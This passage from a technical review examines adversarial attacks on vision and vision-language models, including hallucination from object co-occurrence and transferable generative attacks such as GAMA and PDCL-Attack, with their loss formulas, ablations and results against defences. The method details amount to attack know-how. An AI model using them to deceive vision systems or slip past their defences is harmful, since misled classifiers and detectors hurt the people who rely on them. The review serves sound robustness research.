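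Co-occurrence may not explain the whole difference between random and plausible objects. A plausible object is more likely to have a lookalike in the scene, such as a shopping bag that resembles a handbag. It is also more likely to be in the photograph but missed by the software that checked the labels. Qwen2-VL-7B was part of that software, which may have helped its score.

Other studies also found that models report absent objects that usually appear in a scene. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) tested a model on photographs of dining tables without people, cups or bottles, and the model often reported them anyway. *HII-DPO* (2026) removed objects from their usual scenes and found that the remaining scene could still lead models to name them.

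This last result suggests that co-occurrence can work against an attacker. If a perturbation hides a keyboard but leaves the desk and monitor recognisable, the model's caption may still correctly mention a keyboard.

### Is the error in the encoder or the language model?

An attack on the vision encoder can exploit object co-occurrence directly only if the encoder's features depend on it. If the language model adds the objects that are absent from the image, the attack has to produce features that trigger it to do so. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *NoLan* that the language model is mainly responsible.

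Their first experiment used yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, all of which LLaVA-1.5 had answered incorrectly. They gave the same photographs to LLaVA's CLIP encoder alone and compared each image embedding with the text "A photo of a [object]". CLIP was correct about whether the object was present in 83.0% of cases, so the encoder does not seem to have caused LLaVA's errors.

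But the other published figures undermine this conclusion. CLIP's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%, which together imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so always answering "present" would have scored about 82%. In most of the sampled errors, LLaVA had missed an object that was there. When the object was absent, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. The experiment shows that the encoder often detects objects that LLaVA misses, but not that the encoder is reliable when LLaVA reports an object that is absent.

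The second experiment compared LLaVA's output probabilities with those its language model gave without the image. Ren and colleagues measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it did not, so LLaVA's output was closer to the text-only output when its answers were wrong. Either a strong bias in the language model or a weak or ambiguous signal from the image encoder would explain this, since both give the text more influence.

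Their method, NoLan, uses this difference to correct the answers. It doubles each answer's score with the image and subtracts its score without the image. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" 1.8 with the image, and 2.5 and 1.0 without it. The corrected scores are 1.5 for "yes" and 2.6 for "no", so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". A second version adjusts the strength of the correction for each word.

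The second version improved LLaVA's accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over three datasets when the absent objects were random, and by 5.5 points when they were ones that often appear with objects in the scene. Qwen-VL improved more with random objects (4.1 points) than with co-occurring ones (3.0 points). If the correction mainly removed a reliance on co-occurrence, both models should have improved clearly more with co-occurring objects.

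Without the image, a question like "Is there a chair in the image?" gives the language model no information about what else is in the scene. Subtracting the model's answer to the question alone therefore removes a general preference for "yes" or "no", but not an association between chairs and the table in the photograph. In a caption, however, the text alone can suggest a suitcase once the model has written "taxi".

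A second experiment by Khayatan and colleagues gives better evidence that the language model is involved. They fine-tuned LLaVA to prefer answers that matched the picture, changing only the language model. LLaVA's accuracy on plausible absent objects rose from 58.5% to 81.3%, while its accuracy on present ones fell from 94.9% to 84.3%, so part of the change came from answering "no" more often. But the average still rose from about 77% to 83%, so the encoder's output must have contained information that the original language model did not use well.

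Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, reached a similar view using sentences with a missing word. One sentence about women playing a game on a beach suggested volleyball, but in the photograph the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball. The four models tested sometimes kept the wrong word even after seeing the image. When asked directly, they still recognised that the right object or activity was present in 64% to 93% of these cases, but they rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16% to 30%. A habit of answering "yes" could produce much of this pattern, because "yes" was correct for the first kind of question and "no" for the second.

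### What happens when an attack hides an object

The studies of generative models so far used ordinary or edited photographs, whereas Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, studied what models invent when a perturbation hides an object. They argue that the cause is a gap in the image representation rather than the missing object itself. Existing methods weaken or block the features of the object's region, so these features no longer resemble those around them, and the language model fills the gap with a guess.

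Their alternative, Background-Consistent Re-encoding, makes the object's features look like background. It matches their mean and spread to those of the background patches and pulls each object patch towards a weighted mixture of background patches. A further term keeps the real background's features unchanged. Guesmi and Shafique compared this with a plain mask over the object, with VIP, which suppresses the model's attention to the region, and with PRM, which disturbs patch features throughout the image. These are the results for LLaVA on COCO:

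| Method | Target object hidden | Other objects still mentioned | Objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 100% | 41% | 59% |
| PRM | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| VIP | 88% | 48% | 52% |
| Background-Consistent Re-encoding | 95% | 82% | 18% |

Methods that hid the object equally often produced different rates of invention, which supports the idea that how an attack hides an object matters, not only its absence. The explanation in terms of gaps is less secure. The new method deliberately protects the background, so its captions may be more accurate because it damages less of the scene. Guesmi and Shafique report that removing either of the two terms that blend the object into the background increased invention, which favours their explanation. However, hiding more objects still seems to increase invention. When they applied the method to early, middle and late layers of the encoder, it hid 22%,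 41% and 91% of objects, and the rates of invention were 7%, 11% and 18%.

The last two columns add up to 100% in 23 of the 24 results for attacked images. They don't have to, because one is a share of the objects in the original caption and the other is a share of the objects in the new caption. This raises a doubt about the measurements, and the two columns should not count as independent pieces of evidence.

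The study also did not test whether the invented objects were ones that usually appear in the scene. Some were plausible, such as a sea urchin on a coral reef, produced by the new method. Others were implausible. After VIP hid a person on a park bench, the caption mentioned a fire hydrant and described the scene as an abstract painting. The perturbations also required full access to the victim model. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget of 0.2 would be 51 out of 255, several times the usual limit in transfer attacks.

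### From everyday errors to a transfer attack

If a model associates chairs with tables, an attacker has a reason to try adding chairs, but this is not guaranteed to help on an unseen model. The perturbation still has to move the victim encoder's features towards "chair", which is harder if that encoder differs from the surrogate's. Using part of a fixed perturbation budget on the chair may also weaken the change to the main object, a problem that Cai and colleagues noted for large numbers of helper objects.

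One can test whether models rely on which objects usually appear together by running the same attack with real and with random companion objects, as the first study of detectors did. The equivalent control for GAMA would shuffle only the pairs of classes named in the prompts and keep the text encoder, the loss and the number of prompts the same.

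## How does GAMA use co-occurring classes to train an attack?

GAMA (Generative Adversarial Multi-object Attacks) uses short sentences about pairs of objects to guide how the attack changes an image's features. Aich and colleagues designed it for photographs with several objects, whereas earlier generative attacks such as TAP and BIA focused on images with one main object. The attacker needs a dataset of such photographs, its list of object classes, a surrogate classifier trained on it, and CLIP.

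GAMA uses the sentences only to train the generator. Once trained, the generator perturbs any image in a single pass, without text or CLIP.

### From class names to a text target

The training procedure has six steps:

1. Pair every class with every other class.
2. Drop the pairs that never appear together in the dataset's photographs, using the binary form of the co-occurrence matrix.
3. Write a prompt for each remaining pair, such as "a photo depicts cat and dog", and turn it into an embedding with CLIP's text encoder.
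4. For each batch of training images, draw some of these embeddings at random. The algorithm draws as many as there are images in a batch, which was 16.
5. Compare them with CLIP's embedding of the clean image and keep the least similar one.
6. Update the generator so that the surrogate's features for the perturbed image move towards that text embedding and away from the clean image.

Suppose a dataset has four classes, and its photographs show cats with dogs, both animals with people, and people with boats, but never an animal with a boat. The matrix is then:

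| | Cat | Dog | Person | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dog** | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| **Boat** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Eight of the 12 off-diagonal entries are 1, so the attacker writes eight prompts. Each of the four permitted pairs gets two prompts because "cat and dog" and "dog and cat" count separately. The attacker never writes "A photo depicts cat and boat" because cat and boat are not a permitted pair.

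Suppose a training photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the random draw includes "cat and person", "dog and person" and "person and boat". If CLIP gives them similarities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.17 with the photograph, the target is "person and boat".

The filter only checks that the two named objects fit each other, and the last selection step favours pairs that don't fit the photograph. The aim is to move the image towards a different but believable scene. The target also changes during training, since the next random draw for the same photograph may contain a pair that is even less similar to it.

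### The three loss terms

Let z be the surrogate's features for the clean image and ẑ its features for the perturbed image. CLIP supplies ρ_img, its embedding of the clean image, and ρ_txt, the chosen text embedding. All four are normalised and have K entries, where K is 512 for the version of CLIP in the main experiments. The generator's training minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Surrogate term:** cos(ẑ, z)
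- **Image term:** −‖ρ_img − ẑ‖² / K
- **Text term:** ( ‖ẑ − ρ_txt‖² + max(0, α − ‖ẑ − z‖) ) / K

The surrogate term is BIA's feature distortion loss. The image term pushes the perturbed features away from CLIP's embedding of the clean image. The text term is a triplet contrastive loss, which pulls the perturbed features towards the text and pushes them away from the clean features until the distance between the perturbed and clean features reaches the margin α, which was 1.

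Let the clean features be (1, 0) and the text embedding (0, 1). Before any perturbation, ẑ is also (1, 0). Its squared distance from the text embedding is 1² + 1² = 2, and its distance from the clean features is 0, so the margin adds its full value of 1. The total is 3 before division by K.

If the perturbation moves the features to (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance from the text is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. The distance from the clean features is √(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.89, so the margin term adds only 0.11. The total is now about 0.51.

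For vectors of length 1, a distance of 1 means an angle of 60 degrees. Beyond that angle, the margin adds nothing and only the pull towards the text remains. This pull favours one direction over others that feature distortion treats as equal. For example, the surrogate term is 0 at both (0, 1) and (0, −1), but the text term, before division, is 0 at the first and 4 at the second.

Dividing by K may leave the text term with little influence. In this example, the surrogate term falls by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6. The text term falls by 2.49, but only by about 0.005 after division by 512, which is roughly 80 times smaller than the change in the surrogate term. If the training code follows the published formula and normalises the features to length 1, feature distortion dominates the objective. But the experiments with different versions of CLIP, described below, suggest that CLIP had more influence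 than this calculation implies.

### Two sets of coordinates

The text term compares vectors from two unrelated models. CLIP's image and text embeddings are comparable because its two encoders were trained together, but the surrogate classifier was not trained with them. Its features have the same number of entries as a CLIP embedding, but nothing makes the tenth entry of one correspond to the tenth entry of the other. Moving the surrogate's features towards CLIP's embedding of "person and boat" does not necessarily make the surrogate, or any victim model, detect a person or a boat.

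The meaning of the prompts therefore affects which vector the attack picks, but it isn't clear that it affects what that vector does to the image. The text embeddings may mostly provide varied directions for the features to move in. If so, random vectors of the same length might work just as well, but Aich and colleagues did not test that.

Training also never passes the perturbed image through CLIP, so the gradients carry no information about whether the perturbation moves the image's CLIP embedding closer to the prompt's. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) changed both features in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They kept CLIP's vectors separate from the surrogate's and passed the perturbed image through CLIP. They reported a gain of 1.87 points over GAMA before adding learned prompts.

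### Results at a budget of 10

Aich and colleagues trained generators on Pascal-VOC and on COCO, using three surrogates for each dataset and a perturbation budget of 10. They also adapted earlier generative attacks to the same data. The table shows the average accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers after each attack, compared with 73.83% on clean images.

| Training images | Surrogate | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
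|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | VGG19 | 37.23% | 35.75% | 19.61% |
| VOC | ResNet152 | 43.58% | 36.40% | 22.44% |
| VOC | DenseNet169 | 39.17% | 36.68% | 26.12% |
| COCO | VGG19 | 17.10% | 24.36% | 19.83% |
| COCO | ResNet152 | 24.45% | 24.84% | 23.19% |
| COCO | DenseNet169 | 29.52% | 31.97% | 12.04% |

The 16-point improvement in the paper's abstract comes from the first row. Two of the six victims are VGG networks, like the surrogate, and both BIA and GAMA reduced their accuracy to below 5%. On the other four, average accuracy was 51.4% under BIA and 27.8% under GAMA, so the improvement isn't just an effect of similar architectures.

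With COCO as the training set, TAP beat GAMA when the surrogate was VGG19, and GAMA led by only about one point when it was ResNet152. The VGG19 result contradicts the paper's statement that GAMA beat its closest competitor in all cases on ImageNet. With the same training set and surrogate, TAP also had the better average against classifiers for COCO, classifiers for VOC and COCO object detectors.

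The comparison may also put TAP and BIA at a disadvantage. Their designers used ImageNet to choose which layer to attack. Aich and colleagues note that both methods bring accuracy close to zero when trained on ImageNet, and suggest that the choice of layer does not suit other training sets.

GAMA was much more effective than earlier attacks against four COCO object detectors, although its generator was not trained to attack detection. Detector performance was measured by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and here counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The detectors averaged 0.594 on clean images. A GAMA generator trained on VOC with a ResNet152 surrogate cut this to 0.121, compared with 0.264 for BIA, the strongest earlier attack with that surrogate. With a VGG19 surrogate, the scores were 0.170 for GAMA and 0.244 for CDA.

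GAMA's attacks transferred less well to more distant subjects. Clean accuracy averaged 89.60% on a mixture of small everyday images and close-up images of birds, cars and aircraft. GAMA's generators trained on VOC reduced this to between 56.56% and 61.26%, 5 to 9 points below the accuracy under the best earlier attack with each surrogate.

The larger differences are not due to chance. In *Supplementary material for "GAMA"* (2022), Aich and colleagues trained the VOC generator five times with a VGG19 surrogate, and the standard error was below one point for every victim model. They did not repeat training for the other attacks, so gaps of two or three points in either direction are less certain.

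### How much of the gain comes from language?

In the ablation, Aich and colleagues started with the image loss term alone, then added the text term, then the surrogate term. Each addition strengthened the attack against both victim models, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on both VOC and ImageNet photographs.

This is some evidence that the text term helps, but only part of that term uses text. Its margin pushes the perturbed features away from the surrogate's clean features, which is feature distortion and requires no text. The image term alone does not do this, so the improvement from adding the text term could come from the pull towards the prompt, the push away from the clean features, or both. In the two-dimensional example, the push accounts for 0.89 of the total fall of 2.49.

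GAMA's ablation doesn't test the surrogate and image terms without the text term, so it can't show what text adds to the rest of the attack. GAMA also has to use a surrogate layer whose output matches the size of CLIP's embedding, while BIA and TAP use layers that their designers picked. GAMA's advantage over BIA therefore combines the effect of the two CLIP terms with that of a different layer. Testing the surrogate term alone would separate these effects, but the ablation leaves out that test too.

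The co-occurrence filter has even less direct support. Neither the paper nor its supplement compares co-occurring pairs with arbitrary pairs, or pairs with single class names. The filter may not change much, because the attack uses only the least similar of 16 candidates. An unfiltered list would sometimes produce "cat and boat" instead of "person and boat", and it is unclear why an attack trained with that pair would transfer less well.

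The supplement's comparison of five versions of CLIP is more informative. The table below shows its accuracies for generators trained on VOC, averaged over the six victims. The last row shows BIA with a VGG19 surrogate.

| CLIP version | VOC classifiers | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (used for the main results) | 32.7% | 19.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 48.9% | 32.8% |
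| ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 50.1% | 34.2% |
| BIA, no CLIP | 49.0% | 35.8% |

All five versions of GAMA used text, but the version with ViT-B/32 did slightly worse than BIA on VOC and less than two points better on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are both vision transformers with 512-entry embeddings, and differ mainly in whether they cut the image into patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. If sentences about co-occurring objects were the main cause of GAMA's advantage, it should not have almost disappeared when ViT-B/32 replaced ViT-B/16.

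Aich and colleagues conclude that vision transformer versions of CLIP work better than convolutional ones, but ViT-B/32 had the weakest average in both columns. The text introducing the supplement's table lists ResNet152 as the surrogate, but the ViT-B/16 results almost exactly match the main results for VGG19, so the surrogate for the other rows is uncertain. If it was ResNet152, the relevant BIA averages are 54.4% and 36.4%. GAMA's other versions would then look somewhat better on VOC, but most of the gain on ImageNet would still depend on the choice of CLIP model.

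These results are hard to reconcile with the tiny weight that the formula gives to the CLIP terms. If those terms barely mattered, switching between two CLIP versions with embeddings of the same size should have changed little. Perhaps the code scales the terms differently, or the rows of the table come from different set-ups. Either way, CLIP's influence could come from its image encoder as easily as from its text encoder, since GAMA also uses CLIP as an additional image model, both in the image term and to choose the prompt.

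Later work on the triplet loss gives little reason to think the text makes the attack more effective. *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the loss for a generator that uses CLIP itself as the surrogate, so the image and text features are in the same space. The adapted loss moves the perturbed image towards the least similar class name and away from the correct one. The paper's ablation covers a basic attack with this loss, a feature distortion loss and a classification loss.

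Removing the triplet loss changed the average accuracy of CLIP and a ResNet-50 victim by 0.5 points or less on held-out images. For ResNet-50 alone, the real test of transfer, the direction of the effect depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, the loss strengthened the attack, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy from 55.7% to 54.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy was 52.0% without the loss and 55.2% with it, so the loss weakened the attack. This experiment did not test GAMA's pairs, and the remaining classification loss also used class names. But the triplet loss was more likely to work here than in GAMA, because the text embedding was meaningful in the surrogate's embedding space.

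### A text-free attack on the same kind of scene

The same research group also attacked multi-object photographs without using text. *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022; presented at the WACV conference in 2023) uses the fact that different parts of such a photograph tend to show different things.

Their generator changes the features at one position, such as a person's head, so that they no longer resemble the clean features there and become more like those from other positions, such as a bicycle tyre. The attack needs no class names, object outlines or co-occurrence matrix to find these positions, because it can use any patches from elsewhere in the image as long as their features differ.

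For one perturbed patch, let s₀ be its similarity to the clean patch at the same position and s₁ to s_R its similarities to R other clean patches. The local loss, which the generator tries to increase, is:

−log [ exp(s₀/τ) / ( exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_R/τ) ) ]

The constant τ is 0.07, which amplifies small differences in similarity. Suppose there is only one other patch, and the similarities start at 1 for the patch's own position and 0 for the other patch. The loss is then almost 0. If the perturbation changes these similarities to 0.2 and 0.6, the loss rises to about 5.7. The actual attack uses 128 other patches and averages the loss over several middle layers. It also adds a second loss that increases the distance between the complete clean and perturbed feature maps.

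Both papers used a budget of 10, the same six ImageNet victim models and TAP as a baseline, but their scores are not comparable. The table gives the average ImageNet accuracy after each attack.

| Training images, surrogate | Paper | TAP | The paper's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ResNet152 | Local Patch Differences | 69.91% | 45.12% |
| VOC, ResNet152 | GAMA | 43.58% | 22.44% |
| COCO, DenseNet169 | Local Patch Differences | 42.37% | 27.51% |
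| COCO, DenseNet169 | GAMA | 29.52% | 12.04% |

TAP should score about the same in both papers, but its two results on VOC are 26 points apart, perhaps partly because the papers trained with different batch sizes and numbers of epochs. Comparing GAMA's 22.44% with the patch attack's 45.12% would therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of text.

Each attack's lead over TAP in its own paper is a better but still rough guide. The text-free attack led by 24.8 points on VOC and 14.9 on COCO, while GAMA led by 21.1 and 17.5. GAMA's leads were larger as a proportion of TAP's score, but the text-free attack's were of similar size. Aich, Li and colleagues also attribute much of TAP's weakness to its hand-picked layer, which supports the view that some of GAMA's gain comes from using a different layer.

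More recent studies do not settle the matter. *NAT* (2025), a text-free generative attack that trains separate generators against single neurons, uses GAP, CDA, TAP and BIA as baselines but leaves out GAMA. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) presents DSVA, which takes its guidance from two additional image models, DINO and MAE, that learn from images without captions. This is similar to GAMA's use of CLIP, but without the language. However, an additional image model does not guarantee a better attack. When Wang and colleagues compared generative attacks, CDA and TAP, which have no such model, did best against standard convolutional networks.

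### The context score

Aich and colleagues also used a context score to measure whether GAMA would get past a context check like the one Cai and colleagues studied.

They first perturb every test image and record which pairs of labels the victim model now reports together. This gives a second co-occurrence matrix. Its precision, p, is the share of those pairs that also appear in the matrix for the real labels. The context score is the harmonic mean of p and the misclassification rate m:

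context score = 2pm / (p + m)

If the perturbed images produce 50 different pairs and 45 of them are in the real matrix, p is 0.9. With a misclassification rate of 0.6, the score is the harmonic mean of the two, 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so an attack must both change many labels and produce believable combinations to score well.

GAMA had the highest score on both VOC and COCO, but that doesn't establish that it is the best undetected attack, as Aich and colleagues describe it, because the score also depends on the misclassification rate. In the example, lowering that rate to 0.4 while keeping p at 0.9 reduces the score to 0.55. GAMA generally causes more errors than the other attacks, so it could score highest even if its labels fitted together no better than theirs. The chart doesn't show p separately.

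Because p counts each pair once for the whole test set, an impossible pair lowers it by the same amount whether it appears in one image or a thousand. An actual check would examine images one at a time, so p is not a detection rate either. These were also white-box attacks, in which the surrogate and the victim were the same model, so the scores don't measure whether consistent labels transfer.

### Blurring, and victims outside the test

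Simple defences affected GAMA's lead very differently. A median blur replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. Aich and colleagues applied a 3 × 3 blur before three ImageNet classifiers and tested attacks from generators trained on COCO with a DenseNet169 surrogate. The blur caused a fairly small drop in average accuracy on clean images, from 73.9% to 69.9%.

Without the blur, these classifiers' average accuracy was 14.2% under GAMA and 32.7% under TAP. With the blur, it was 35.9% and 38.0%, so GAMA's lead over TAP shrank from about 18 points to 2. Much of that lead therefore seems to depend on fine pixel detail, which would be unexpected if GAMA mainly changed the apparent scene.

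Neural Representation Purifier, a network trained to remove perturbations, did not help. With the purifier, accuracy was 11.4% under GAMA, lower than without it, and 23.7% under BIA, the next strongest attack. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images, was much more effective. A ResNet-50 trained this way stayed at about 45% accuracy under every attack, within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean images.

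Nearly all of these victims were image classifiers or object detectors. None was a generative vision-language model, so the results do not show whether GAMA would make such a model produce wrong captions or answers. In the closest test, reported in the supplement, Aich and colleagues gave perturbed VOC photographs to CLIP and showed examples in which its top two labels changed. They did not report a success rate, and CLIP had guided the training, so it was not an unseen model.

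The classifiers were also mostly convolutional networks, whereas many vision-language models use vision transformers as their vision encoders. Ye and colleagues tested a GAMA generator trained on VOC against both kinds of network. Its attacks lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.9% to 22.3%, but a vision transformer's only from 54.7% to 38.3%.

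## Does a learned prompt guide the attack better than a fixed one?

Aich and colleagues wrote GAMA's prompts by hand and did not test other wordings. Yang and colleagues' PDCL-Attack (prompt-driven contrastive learning) trains the prompt before the generator. They also tested the attack with a fixed prompt, so one of their comparisons changes only the prompt.

### How prompt learning works

CLIP's text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each word of a prompt. In "a photo of a dog", the first four words are context and "dog" is the class name. Prompt learning keeps the class name and replaces the context vectors with trainable ones. The learned prompt need not correspond to any English phrase.

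The training uses labelled photographs. Let φ be CLIP's embedding of an image and τᵢ its embedding of the prompt for class i. CLIP's probability for that class is:

p(i) = exp( cos(τᵢ, φ) / λ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(τⱼ, φ) / λ )

Here λ is a constant from CLIP's training. Gradient steps change the context vectors to raise the probability of the correct class, while both of CLIP's encoders stay fixed.

Suppose there are only two classes, and a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.26 with the cat prompt and 0.24 with the dog prompt. With λ = 0.01, the probability of "cat" is e²⁶ / (e²⁶ + e²⁴) ≈ 0.88. If new context vectors change the similarities to 0.28 and 0.23, the probability rises to 0.99.

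Yang and colleagues trained 16 context vectors, shared by all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on 16 photographs per class. This raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 71.9%. They argue that the learned prompt gives text features that generalise better, but accuracy rose less on four variants of the dataset, which include sketches and unusually hard photographs. The gains there were 3.3, 0.2, 1.1 and 0.6 points.

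### The loss, and how it differs from GAMA's

Once the prompt is trained, its vectors stay fixed and the generator's training begins. As in GAMA, the text target is the least similar of 16 random candidates, but these are single class names instead of co-occurring pairs. The generator minimises BIA's feature distortion term plus a text term:

‖φ′ − τ′‖² + max(0, α − ‖φ′ − τ‖)²

In this formula, φ′ is CLIP's embedding of the perturbed image, τ′ is the text embedding of the selected wrong class and τ is that of the true class. All three have length 1, and the margin α is 1. The first part pulls the perturbed image towards the wrong class, and the second pushes it away from the true one.

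Yang and colleagues think that GAMA's mixing of surrogate and CLIP features hinders training. In their text term, every vector comes from CLIP, and the gradients pass through CLIP's vision encoder. Their attack can therefore use the same middle layer of the surrogate that BIA uses. Unlike GAMA, their attack needs the true label of every training image.

However, the push away from the true class may do very little. As in GAMA, the margin makes the push zero beyond an angle of 60 degrees, which is a similarity of 0.5. CLIP rarely gives a photograph and a matching sentence a similarity that high, and about 0.3 is more typical. At 0.3 the distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.18, which is outside the margin, so the push is zero before the attack starts. If the similarity to the wrong class is 0.15, the pull toward it contributes 1.70 and provides the whole gradient of the text term.

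The true labels therefore matter mainly for training the prompt, unless the learned prompt greatly raises these similarities. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the attack's strength to the true-class text, but their ablation does not remove that text from the loss.

### What each step adds

The table shows average accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Every generator was trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. The cross-domain victims are nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, whose clean accuracy averages 90.81%. The cross-model victims are eight ImageNet classifiers, whose clean accuracy averages 75.63%. LTP is another name for TAP.

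| Attack | Guidance | Cross-domain | Cross-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Surrogate features only | 49.91% | 43.28% |
| BIA | Surrogate features only | 51.07% | 42.93% |
| GAMA | Adds CLIP's clean image features and text | 48.56% | 40.91% |
| PDCL-Attack, fixed prompt | New loss, with CLIP's perturbed image features and true labels | 46.69% | 40.35% |
| PDCL-Attack, learned prompt | Same loss, with 16 learned context vectors | 43.91% | 38.60% |

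GAMA improves on BIA by 2.5 points cross-domain, but it adds both an image model and text, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of language. LTP, which uses neither, gains almost half as much over BIA. The new loss with a fixed prompt improves on GAMA by 1.9 points cross-domain and 0.6 points cross-model. It changes the image features, the label access and the kind of text together, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of language either.

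Learning the prompt improves the result by 2.8 points cross-domain and 1.8 cross-model. This comparison changes only the prompt, and it gives the largest cross-domain gain of the three steps. However, the learned prompt is also four times as long as the fixed one. Yang and colleagues tested other prompts on the cross-domain victims:

| Prompt | Context words | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
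| "a photo style of a [class]" | 5 | 46.14% |
| "a photo of a [class]" | 4 | 46.69% |
| "a sketch of a [class]" | 4 | 47.02% |
| "a sketch style of a [class]" | 5 | 47.70% |
| "a [random vector] style of a [class]" | 5 | 47.81% |
| Learned | 4 | 45.44% |
| Learned | 16 | 43.91% |

A learned prompt with four context vectors beats the four-word prompt "a photo of a" by 1.25 points, which is less than the 1.67-point gap between the best and worst hand-written prompts. It beats the best hand-written prompt by only 0.70 points. Increasing the number of learned vectors from four to 16 adds another 1.53 points. A random vector did about as well as the word "sketch" in the same position, so the word's meaning seems to have mattered little.

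These comparisons also vary with the random seed. Across three seeds, the full attack left cross-domain accuracy at 43.91%, 44.24% and 43.38%, which is fairly stable. Cross-model accuracy was 38.60%, 39.51% and 40.06%, and the main results use the lowest figure, 38.60%. Using the mean of 39.39% instead reduces the learned prompt's cross-model gain over the fixed one from 1.8 points to about 1.

Even the cross-domain gain is not clearly due to language. The context vectors were learned from 16,000 labelled photographs, and they make the 1,000 class embeddings a better image classifier. Yang and colleagues did not run a control that represents each class by the average CLIP embedding of its photographs, without a text encoder.

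Text embeddings could also be averaged. To train a more robust CLIP, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) computes perturbations against the average embedding of several descriptions, because perturbations made against the word "dog" may not work against "a barking animal".

### The same group's attack without text

Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) had already improved BIA by about as much in *FACL-Attack*, without text or CLIP. They split images into frequency bands, where low frequencies hold broad areas of colour and high frequencies hold fine detail. They reason that the low and high bands vary between datasets, while the middle band carries shapes that many models rely on. During training they randomise the low and high bands of the input and use a second loss to push apart the middle-band features of the clean and perturbed images.

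On the same nine cross-domain victims, accuracy averaged over three runs was 44.05% under FACL-Attack and 43.84% under PDCL-Attack. Randomising the input bands alone lowered accuracy to 46.24%, which is slightly stronger than PDCL-Attack with its standard fixed prompt.

The two papers' cross-model tests have five unseen victim models in common. The models' accuracy averaged 26.7% under FACL-Attack, which uses no text, and 28.6% under PDCL-Attack's best run, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. FACL-Attack was stronger on four of the five. The PDCL-Attack paper discusses FACL-Attack as earlier work but leaves it out of its results, so its tables don't show that a text-free attack does as well. Text might still help if an attacker combined the two methods, but neither paper tested this.

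Training PDCL-Attack took about 33 hours, compared with 12 for BIA. As with GAMA, only training takes longer. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, PDCL-Attack with a perturbation budget of 9 reduced cross-domain accuracy to 50.23%, close to BIA's 51.07% with a budget of 10, so its advantage is roughly equivalent to one unit of budget.

PDCL-Attack's lead was larger with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate. Cross-domain accuracy fell to 20.25% under PDCL-Attack, compared with 27.46% under GAMA, 27.67% under LTP and 29.23% under BIA. This is the best evidence that the method as a whole helps, but there is no fixed-prompt result for this surrogate, so we don't know how much the learned prompt contributed. Changing only the surrogate from VGG-16 to DenseNet-169 lowered accuracy under BIA by 22 points, three times as much as switching from BIA to PDCL-Attack did with VGG-16.

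### Vision transformers and defended models

PDCL-Attack had little effect on vision transformers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 79.56% to 65.53% and of the larger ViT-L/16 from 80.86% to 72.52%. BIA lowered them to 67.05% and 73.23%, so CLIP and the learned prompt together reduced accuracy by only a further 1.5 points or so at most. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, GAMA was slightly stronger than PDCL-Attack on both transformers, and CDA, which uses no text, was stronger than both attacks on ViT-B/16.

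These are disappointing results for an attack guided by CLIP, whose vision encoder here was itself a ViT-B/16.

JPEG compression weakened both attacks considerably. Inception-v3's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 57.9% under PDCL-Attack and from 41.2% to 63.8% under BIA, while clean accuracy was 74.7%. Adversarial training removed most of the difference between the attacks. An adversarially trained Inception-v3 scored 66.3% under PDCL-Attack and 68.5% under BIA, and a similarly trained Inception-ResNet-v2 scored 75.1% under both.

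### Updating the prompt during the attack

PDCL-Attack fixes its prompt before training the generator. The mutual-modality attack by Ye and colleagues alternates between training the generator to mislead CLIP and changing the prompt so that CLIP recognises the perturbed images again. It repeats this cycle ten times, so the generator has to keep finding perturbations that work against a changed prompt.

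The prompt here consists of real words. To choose which words to replace, the method masks each one and measures how far CLIP's confidence in the wrong class falls. If it falls far enough, the language model GPT-2 generates replacements, and the method keeps the one that does most to restore the correct class.

The target of transfer was a ResNet-50, with a budget of about 10. Its accuracy after each version of the attack was:

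| Prompt during training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Random words from GPT-2 | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Words chosen to restore the match | 25.3% | 41.8% |

On ImageNet, random words produced about half of the 29-point improvement, so varying the wording helped even when nobody chose the words to counter the attack. On CIFAR-10, random words did not help. The full method outperformed random words by about 14 points on both datasets, a much larger effect than that of PDCL-Attack's learned prompt.

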